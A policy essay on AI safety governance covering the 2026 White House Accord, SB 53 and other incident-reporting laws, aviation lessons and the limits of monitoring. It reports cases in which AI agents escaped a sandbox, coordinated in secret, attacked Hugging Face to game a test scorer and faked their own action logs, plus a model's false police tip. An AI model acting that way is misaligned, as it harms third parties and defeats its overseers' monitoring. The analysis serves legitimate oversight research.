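Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because the pledge was voluntary. Most safety promises that American AI companies have made to the federal government are also voluntary, and the Trump administration prefers it that way. People who hold the iterative view can argue that if everyone is still learning how to make AI safe, companies should be free to change the rules as they learn. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a good test of that defence.

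### The White House Accord

Sundar Pichai signed the Accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. President Trump also signed it. "Super intelligence" is his new name for all artificial intelligence, so the Accord covers today's frontier models.

The text fits on one page. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control and audit:

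1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
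4. An independent committee of the board of directors that hears from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), they were already doing some of this or had promised to.

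As written, the Accord suits the iterative view well, because most of it is about finding and correcting errors. The clause on hacking seems to draw on experience, since Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other people's systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

The Accord lacks most of what would make an unwilling company comply. It had no deadlines when the companies signed it, and Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that it named no auditors. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that it also states no consequences for a company that ignores it. None of the four layers gives anyone the power to stop a release. The board committee must see that problems get fixed, but a company could release the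 model first and fix them later. The company also doesn't have to publish the auditor's findings.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". He explained that the companies would police one another because "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it all. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

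The companies have since filled one of the gaps. In early December, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They did this about ten weeks after the signing, far faster than Congress usually amends a law. But a company that misses one of these dates still faces no stated penalty.

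### Why the rules might be better left voluntary

The best argument for voluntary rules is that nobody yet knows what the right rules are. Amodei makes this argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay in which he goes on to ask for binding rules. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well, and on the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can seldom foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

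Amodei says Anthropic has run into this problem several times with its own Responsible Scaling Policy. If a company writes a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, it may end up spending 95% of its effort on items that hardly matter, while the list omits some of the biggest dangers. A law with the same flaws would be much harder to rewrite than a company's own list.

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a sixfold safety margin in its tests, which the company dropped in 2024. If Congress had copied the 2023 policy into law, companies might still be spending time and money on a measurement that doesn't work. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, whereas Anthropic has often revised its policy within months.

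The vice president also said on the day of the signing that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defends the Accord more specifically, arguing that companies need room to innovate in safety as well as in capability. This is a good point if alignment can be fixed by iteration, because a law that prescribed today's safeguards could discourage a developer from trying better ones.

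### Who pays for an error

Iteration also requires someone to notice a failure, tell the people who can fix it, and make sure they do. Under a voluntary system, the company decides whether to do these things, and it may not gain from them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard costs a company $300 million in computing and lost time, and cuts the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, to society as a whole. But if the company would bear only a third of the damage, and hospitals, banks and other outsiders would bear the rest, the safeguard is worth only about $167 million to the company, so it saves money by skipping it.

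Suppose a safeguard costs a company *c* and reduces the chance of an accident by *d*. Let *L* be the damage the accident would do and *s* the share of that damage the company would bear. Society gains from the safeguard if *c* < *dL*, but the company gains only if *c* < *sdL*. A voluntary promise is least reliable when *c* lies between *sdL* and *dL*.

When Trump says the companies themselves are at stake, he is in effect claiming that *s* is close to one. That may be true of an accident that mainly drives away customers, but not of the largest accidents, because shareholders can't lose more than their company is worth. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If a company worth $2 trillion did $20 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most a tenth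 of it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who complains that the American people bear the costs of AI companies' decisions, wants strong legal liability as well as regulation. Liability would raise *s*, but not beyond this limit.

A company that reports a fault may lose customers and attract investigators, while its rivals learn about the same weakness without taking those risks. A company in a close race may also prefer not to look for faults that would delay its next model. Basu writes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, people inside OpenAI had noticed the danger, but executives didn't act on their warnings.

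The Accord's board committee might help in such a case, if the warnings reached it and its members were willing to overrule the executives. Three of the signatories had disclosed embarrassing incidents without the Accord. Companies do sometimes report their errors voluntarily, but outsiders can't tell how many they don't report.

### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

The Accord has a precedent. In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight promises from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) included testing models for dangers, protecting their weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and sharing information about risks.

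Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the sixteen companies had visibly kept these promises by the end of 2024. They split the promises into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed it had met the indicator, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team discussed any disagreement.

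The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

For the iterative view, the averages matter less than the fact that companies did worst on several of the promises that would help other people find their errors or limit the damage. Every company published what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. But the average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and half the companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government, and only seven companies belonged to a forum that shared information about risks. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

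A company that scored zero on a promise may still have kept it. Apart from the promise to report publicly on their models, the companies never agreed to publish evidence of what they did, and some have good reason to keep security measures secret. Several of the companies with zeros on protecting weights, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are not mainly known for building frontier models. The scores can also be too generous. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images because their models didn't make any.

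Wang and colleagues also can't tell whether the promises changed anything, since the companies might have done the same without them. They blame much of this uncertainty on the design of the commitments. The government didn't set up a way to monitor compliance, and much of the wording was so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed in about a quarter of cases. The Accord improves on this by requiring an outside auditor. But the auditor will report to the company's board, so a researcher who repeats the study in 2028 may again have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

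### The 2026 Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and relies more on expert judgement. Seven specialists graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and the companies' answers to a survey. Each specialist decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where 4.0 is an A and zero is an F.

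The table shows how the Accord's signatories did on both assessments.

| Signatory | 2023 indicators met | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the Index) | 77% | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) | F |
| xAI | Did not sign in 2023 | F (0.65) | F |
| Nvidia | 50% | Not graded | Not graded |

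The three Chinese companies and the French company Mistral scored between 0.33 and 0.88. The institute had also graded eight of the companies in December 2025. Four of those eight received a lower grade this time, and only Meta received a higher one.

These grades call for some caution. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so it is hardly neutral about AI companies. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so it is difficult to tell whether a falling average reflects worse conduct or stricter grading. Still, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, and anyone can check this against the companies' published policies. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) describes a voluntary system that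 began to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. This is some evidence that binding rules work, though the frameworks often still lacked measurable thresholds or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Law isn't sufficient either, since Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which has stricter AI rules than the United States.

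Some of the institute's advice applies directly to the Accord. The institute wants OpenAI to stop letting its leadership override its safety advisory group, and says it isn't clear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release against executives' wishes. A company could set up all four of the Accord's layers and still have both problems.

### Amodei's case for binding rules

In 2023 and 2024, Amodei thought it was too early for detailed safety laws. Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon or act dangerously by itself, but did not know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. It therefore supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei hoped the evidence would later let legislators write narrower laws aimed at the worst risks.

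By June 2026, he thought the time had come. He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities threatened banks, infrastructure and national security. He expected serious biological risks to follow, and perhaps serious risks from AI acting by itself soon after. He now wants governments to treat frontier models like aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers.

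| | White House Accord | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The six signatories | Every developer of a model above a set amount of training compute |
| Who checks | An auditor the company hires | A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects |
| What they check | Whether the company's controls work | Risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the others |
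| Who can stop a release | Nobody outside the company | The government |
| Incidents | Reports to a board committee | Prompt reporting of safety incidents in the four areas |

Amodei would also require strong security for model weights. To prevent abuse, he would limit officials' power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

Amodei's earlier and later positions are consistent, because he applies the iterative view to legislation. Governments start with a light rule, learn from the results, and write a stricter one. This works if the evidence arrives before the harm becomes irreversible and if governments act on it in time. Amodei worries that they are already at least a year behind. He adds that the most powerful systems may soon be less like aircraft than like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and may then need much tougher rules.

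### What aviation can teach

When an aviation regulator grounds an aircraft, airlines and manufacturers must comply. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the design and let Boeing's employees do much of the checking. After the crashes, it grounded the aircraft for 20 months while Boeing corrected the flight-control software that had contributed to both.

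The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about Amodei's model, because a regulator that relies too much on the company it regulates can approve something dangerous. It also shows why binding power is useful when failures can be corrected. Regulators kept the aircraft grounded until Boeing fixed the fault, whatever the delay cost.

But investigators learned what was wrong with the MAX from its crashes, and the rest of the world survived to apply what they learned. A regulator deciding whether to approve the first system that could take power from humans would have no such crashes to study. Someone who thinks alignment must work the first time could still support Amodei's proposal for today's models, but wouldn't trust it for that decision.

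His proposal also gives the government power only over deployment, but the first critical try could happen inside a company before any release. To cover that case, the law would have to define internal use as deployment or require approval before training continues.

### The objections to a regulator

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The concern is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the regulator meant to restrain it. A large company can pay for tests and lawyers more easily than a small one, and it can lend the regulator experts who favour its methods. Anthropic also planned to back its legislative proposal with substantial money.

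The compute threshold answers part of this objection, since it would exempt a start-up that trains small models. A company that trains above a high threshold already spends so much on computing that testing would probably cost little by comparison. Large companies could still shape the tests to suit themselves, but they have even more influence under the Accord. Zuckerberg told reporters that the companies' leaders had drafted its principles, and the companies will also write the standards and hire the auditors.

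Officials might also use the power to block releases against companies they dislike. They already have some of this power. In June 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. In August, the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but declined to publish it. Companies can't easily learn from unpublished rules or be sure that their rivals are subject to the same ones. A published standard with a right of appeal would limit officials' discretion but not remove it.

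The tests may also not be good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes federal rules that include evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the plan reads like a list of obligations, when in fact they form a sequence and depend on prerequisites the plan doesn't state. Congress can require an evaluation, but somebody has to know how to do it. METR doubted that even Anthropic's methods for evaluating misalignment were good enough. A regulator relying on similar evidence for a much more capable model would have to approve it on weak grounds or block it without being able to say what would change the decision.

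The government already has staff to start with. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that let CAISI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department, examine models before and after release. Such a body can be very exposed to politics, as when one CAISI director, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out after four days. CAISI could already gain experience with tests for hacking and weapons, where evaluators at least know what a dangerous result looks like, but a pass mark for alignment would be much harder to write.

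### Binding rules that can change

The main argument for voluntary rules is that people can revise them quickly, but how easily a rule can change is separate from whether companies have to follow it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and changes often. The 2023 White House commitments were also voluntary, but companies were meant to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, with no schedule for improving the vague wording. A law with a fixed compute threshold would be binding and slow to change. A legislature could also write a binding law that lets a regulator update the details.

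The lasting part of such a law would only require developers above some threshold to let independent evaluators test their models, to report the results, and not to release a model that fails. The regulator would decide which tests to use, what counts as failing and where the threshold lies, and review these choices on a schedule. If Congress had passed a law like this in 2023, the regulator could have dropped the sixfold margin as easily as Anthropic did, without freeing companies from the duty to test.

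Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a framework in August under which the government could accredit private evaluators to help examine developers, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated AI research, the ability most likely to make AI progress outpace any fixed schedule for reviewing the standards. They would have to report important changes within four business days.

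Frequent reports matter because an annual review could easily be too slow. OpenAI's models took about six months to go from High to Critical for hacking. At that pace, models could cross two levels between annual reviews. A regulator that saw the reports could start a review early.

It also matters who can relax a rule, and when. Anthropic may have been right that its AI R&D-4 threshold was badly designed when it removed it. Under a binding rule, it would have had to persuade a regulator who had no model to sell. The law could also require the regulator to publish its reasons for relaxing a rule and to keep applying the old rule to models already trained. Tighter rules could take effect at once, as the FAA's emergency orders do when it discovers a dangerous fault.

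A regulator with this much freedom can make mistakes, and a government friendly to AI companies could use that freedom to weaken the rules. Congress could limit the damage by writing into law a minimum standard that the regulator could add to but not weaken. Because Congress would be slow to correct this minimum, it would have to be simple, such as a ban on releasing a model that no independent evaluator has examined.

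People who hold the iterative view have good reason to want such a law, since it would make companies correct the errors that everyone is supposed to learn from. People who think alignment must work the first time would also want binding rules, but ones that are much harder to relax. They think a regulator that loosened the wrong rule before the first critical try would have no chance to tighten it again.

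## Transparency and incident-reporting laws

The AI safety laws that American states have passed mostly require disclosure. A company decides how to make its models safe, but it must publish its precautions and tell officials about certain failures. California passed the first in September 2025, followed by New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act includes similar duties.

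*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends California's law as a source of evidence for writing better rules later, much as Amodei once defended transparency laws. Companies design the precautions because they know the most about the technology, and officials check their claims. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the legislature drew on. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* similarly praises the law for letting the state build rules around risks people have actually seen.

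Incident-reporting laws apply the iterative view to a whole industry. Developers can learn from their own failures without any law, but a reporting law is supposed to let their rivals and the government learn from them too.

### From one company's failure to everyone's lesson

For iteration to fix alignment, someone has to detect each failure, and the company has to report it. Investigators then have to find the cause, and developers have to correct it, including those whose systems have the same fault but haven't yet had an accident. Finally, officials have to change the rules so that the correction no longer depends on each company's goodwill.

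Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers share a hidden fault, and that each has a 10% chance per month of a serious failure because of it. One of them fails. If the other nine take *t* months to learn about the fault and fix it, the expected number of further failures is

9 × (1 − 0.9^*t*).

That is 0.9 failures if they take one month and about 4.2 if they take six. If the first company does not report the fault, most of the others will eventually discover it through their own failures. The delay includes every step from detection to correction, and a legal deadline for reporting shortens only one of those steps.

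### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send, normally every three months, the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The law protects employees working on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

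SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework. The company can change the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this, and the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

A company must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

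1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

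A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without human supervision.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines incidents the same way as California's law but sets a shorter reporting deadline. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the California and New York definitions. Its main addition is a yearly independent third-party audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call a significant step beyond the other two laws.

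The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies can show that they comply by following a detailed, voluntary Code of Practice published in 2025.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code |
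|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and risk summaries for each new model | Same as California | Much the same as California | A summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of the safety framework and model reports where needed to limit risk |
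| What counts as an incident | The four kinds above | The same four | The same four | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
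| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

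A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could owe the EU up to $600 million in penalties, but California at most $1 million.

Federal law could override the state laws, but has not yet done so. The White House has issued an executive order to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill that would block state rules on AI model development for three years but has not been formally introduced. SB 53 lets California accept reports made under a federal standard at least as strict as its own, so a national law could replace the state system without ending mandatory reporting.

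### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May, an internal team had already seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, the company opened a security incident. The leaders handling it did not understand the significance of the messages. They fixed the problems they knew about, and the hacking tests resumed.

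The attack on Hugging Face's systems began within a week. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped it without help. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July. OpenAI's security system raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the attack to its own tests the next day. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and disclosed its part publicly on 21 July. A spokesperson said it had also been in touch with law enforcement.

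OpenAI then let three outside investigators work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work separately had used a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents that began cheating had been given unsolvable tasks. They looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

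This is useful to any developer that runs similar tests, and OpenAI's figures support it. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Other developers can check their own tests for impossible tasks and reward models for reporting that they are stuck. OpenAI is expanding its training to do this.

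OpenAI also extended its monitoring, in which AI systems read its models' written reasoning, to tests like these. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

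METR could not establish whether these changes were adequate, because OpenAI's response was outside the investigation's scope. The activity in May was also outside it, because OpenAI had limited the inquiry to 26 June through 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR worried that its findings might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It admits that this worry affected some judgement calls in drafting, but stands by its conclusions.

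An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about not being invited back. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site. The investigation could examine what OpenAI's managers knew before July and why they let the tests continue, which METR had to leave out.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

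California's emergency office decided that OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, one of the office's deputy directors said the attack "did not meet the threshold".

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law might not apply. Nobody was hurt and no catastrophe occurred, which leaves only the fourth kind of incident. To qualify, the agents must have deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, they must have done so outside a test designed to bring out deception, and the deception must have shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

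In July, outsiders could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR later found that the agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked entries, all of them small. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, since they were mostly trying to fool the scorer. But OpenAI relied partly on these records to monitor the agents, so the first condition was arguably met.

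KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading is closer to the wording of the law. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

They think the last condition is the hardest to meet, because the damage was far from catastrophic. In its own August assessment, however, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that models were now capable enough for a real loss of control to be possible. That admission and METR's evidence make a reasonable case that OpenAI should have reported the attack.

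Most of this evidence came too late, because if the 15 days began on 20 July, they ended on 4 August, three weeks before METR published. Arnold and Llerena object that companies have to establish deception and catastrophic risk before they know whether to report, when reports are supposed to help people discover them. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and security failures even if nobody had been harmed. A company could send a simple notice first and the details later.

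Even a mandatory report might have revealed little, because SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description of it, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI voluntarily published far more.

The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition and would have led to much the same result, but neither was in force. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly outside audits.

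The EU's position is less clear. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. This exemption probably covers the internal model responsible for most of the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had apparently already released, also took part, accounting for about 5% of the activity by Greenblatt's estimate. If that brings the incident within the Act, officials would still have to decide whether the harm was serious. The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI could not safely assume that it had no duty to report.

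### The false tip in Philadelphia

Also in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October, along with other unintended actions its models had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

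Hugging Face caught the attack on its own servers, but the police had little reason to trace the false tip because it was marked as spam. Detection therefore depended mostly on Anthropic checking what its model had done, which helps explain the delay.

None of the four laws would clearly have required a report, because nobody was hurt and Claude had given false information to the police rather than deceiving Anthropic to escape its controls. A tip marked as spam is also hard to describe as serious harm under the EU's definition.

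The laws would not have prevented the delay in any case, because their deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident, so a company that isn't looking for incidents has no deadline to meet. New York's deadline starts a little earlier than California's, once the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

A legislature could fix this by requiring companies to monitor their models. OpenAI asked California for such a rule in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company wants SB 53 to cover models in training and evaluation, and to make developers watch for serious incidents. But it would define those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could break through another party's security and expose confidential information, which would exclude the Philadelphia tip.

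Anthropic made one substantial correction by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This should prevent similar accidents in testing while the company works out what went wrong.

### What reports have changed so far

There is little public evidence that reports filed under these laws have changed how companies work. The clearest example of a filed report is the one covered in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant website and used it to pass messages. A European Commission spokesperson said that such reports must be precise about the measures a company intends to take, but wouldn't say when this one arrived. The timing matters because a prompt report could have alerted officials to unauthorised communication between agents before the July attack, while a report filed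 only after journalists uncovered the incident would have added much less.

In California, companies and members of the public can file confidential incident reports through a Cal OES portal. Cal OES will publish anonymous annual summaries from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee in California, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Confidential reports may have led to changes that aren't public, but outsiders can't currently learn from the reports.

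Voluntary disclosure has had more visible effects. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement, which suggests that OpenAI's admission led them to check their own systems, or at least to speak up. OpenAI then asked for a stricter version of a law it had not supported before the governor signed it.

On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to rewrite SB 53. *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) says it would cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents and cut the normal reporting deadline to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. The state would also assign "embedded evaluators", outside assessors with lasting access, to work inside large developers, and the emergency office could issue orders to contain an incident.

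The Hugging Face case shows where the time went:

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| From the first internal sighting to the security alarm | 8 weeks |
| From the alarm to public disclosure | 2 days |
| From disclosure to the published investigations | 5 weeks |
| From the investigations to a bill changing the law | 15 weeks |

A 24-hour deadline would have saved about a day in this case, while better detection could have saved weeks and perhaps prevented the attack. The bill still has to pass, so the rule change is also slow for a technology that can cross a company's danger thresholds within months.

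SB 53 requires a yearly review only of its definitions of frontier models and developers, although Newsom's office says the state designed the law to be updated. The law does not require anyone to reconsider its definition of an incident, which failed in July. New York's yearly report can recommend changes to any part of that state's law, so New York is better placed to learn from a gap like this one.

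### How aviation learns from near misses

Aviation had a similar problem half a century ago. In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood the instructions for approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United analysed the danger and warned its own pilots, but had no good way to tell its competitors. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

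NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. It removes identifying details from the reports and makes them available for study. NASA can't punish anyone, and the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This gives people a reason to admit mistakes that nobody else noticed.

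American airlines also have to notify accident investigators at once about certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if everyone lands safely. Three of SB 53's four categories cover incidents only after someone is hurt or a catastrophic risk causes harm. Under a similar rule for AI to the one for airlines, an AI agent's break-in to another company's servers would be reportable even if it caused no damage.

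Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports so that those that look hardest for faults don't suffer for finding them. This would help with near misses, but anonymity is harder to preserve when only a few companies build frontier models. Investigators of a serious accident also need to know which company had it. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, including the motives behind an agent's behaviour. Aviation uses both methods, with confidential reports for small errors and full investigations for crashes.

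Reporting a problem doesn't guarantee that it will be corrected. After the first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, regulators told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the model keep flying, and the second crash came less than five months later. Still, the loss of an aircraft doesn't stop aviation authorities from investigating what went wrong.

If pilots keep reporting as before and the number of control failures falls, the aircraft are probably getting safer, because aircraft don't hide their faults. But a fall in reports of AI deception could mean either that models deceive less or that they have become harder to catch. An AI reporting system therefore needs to measure how well companies can detect bad behaviour, such as by tracking how often their monitors catch violations that testers have planted.

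### When nobody is left to file a report

If alignment must work the first time, a more basic objection to learning from incidents is that the decisive failure would leave nobody able to report it or act on the report.

The natural reply is that near misses come before an irrecoverable failure. In the worked example with eleven generations, 99% of failures in the first ten are recoverable, and companies that learn from them could enter the eleventh much better prepared. The Hugging Face attack looks like a near miss. Agents cooperated without permission, tampered with records and attacked an outsider, and people stopped them in time to study what had happened.

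But that near miss may have been a warning about a different failure. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they wrote down much of their reasoning where investigators could read it. The faked entries METR found were easy to notice. An AI able to take power might have other aims and hide them much better. Removing impossible tasks from a test would stop one cause of the July attack without showing that such an AI was safe. People also learn only from the near misses they detect, so incident records will contain more clumsy attempts than skilful ones.

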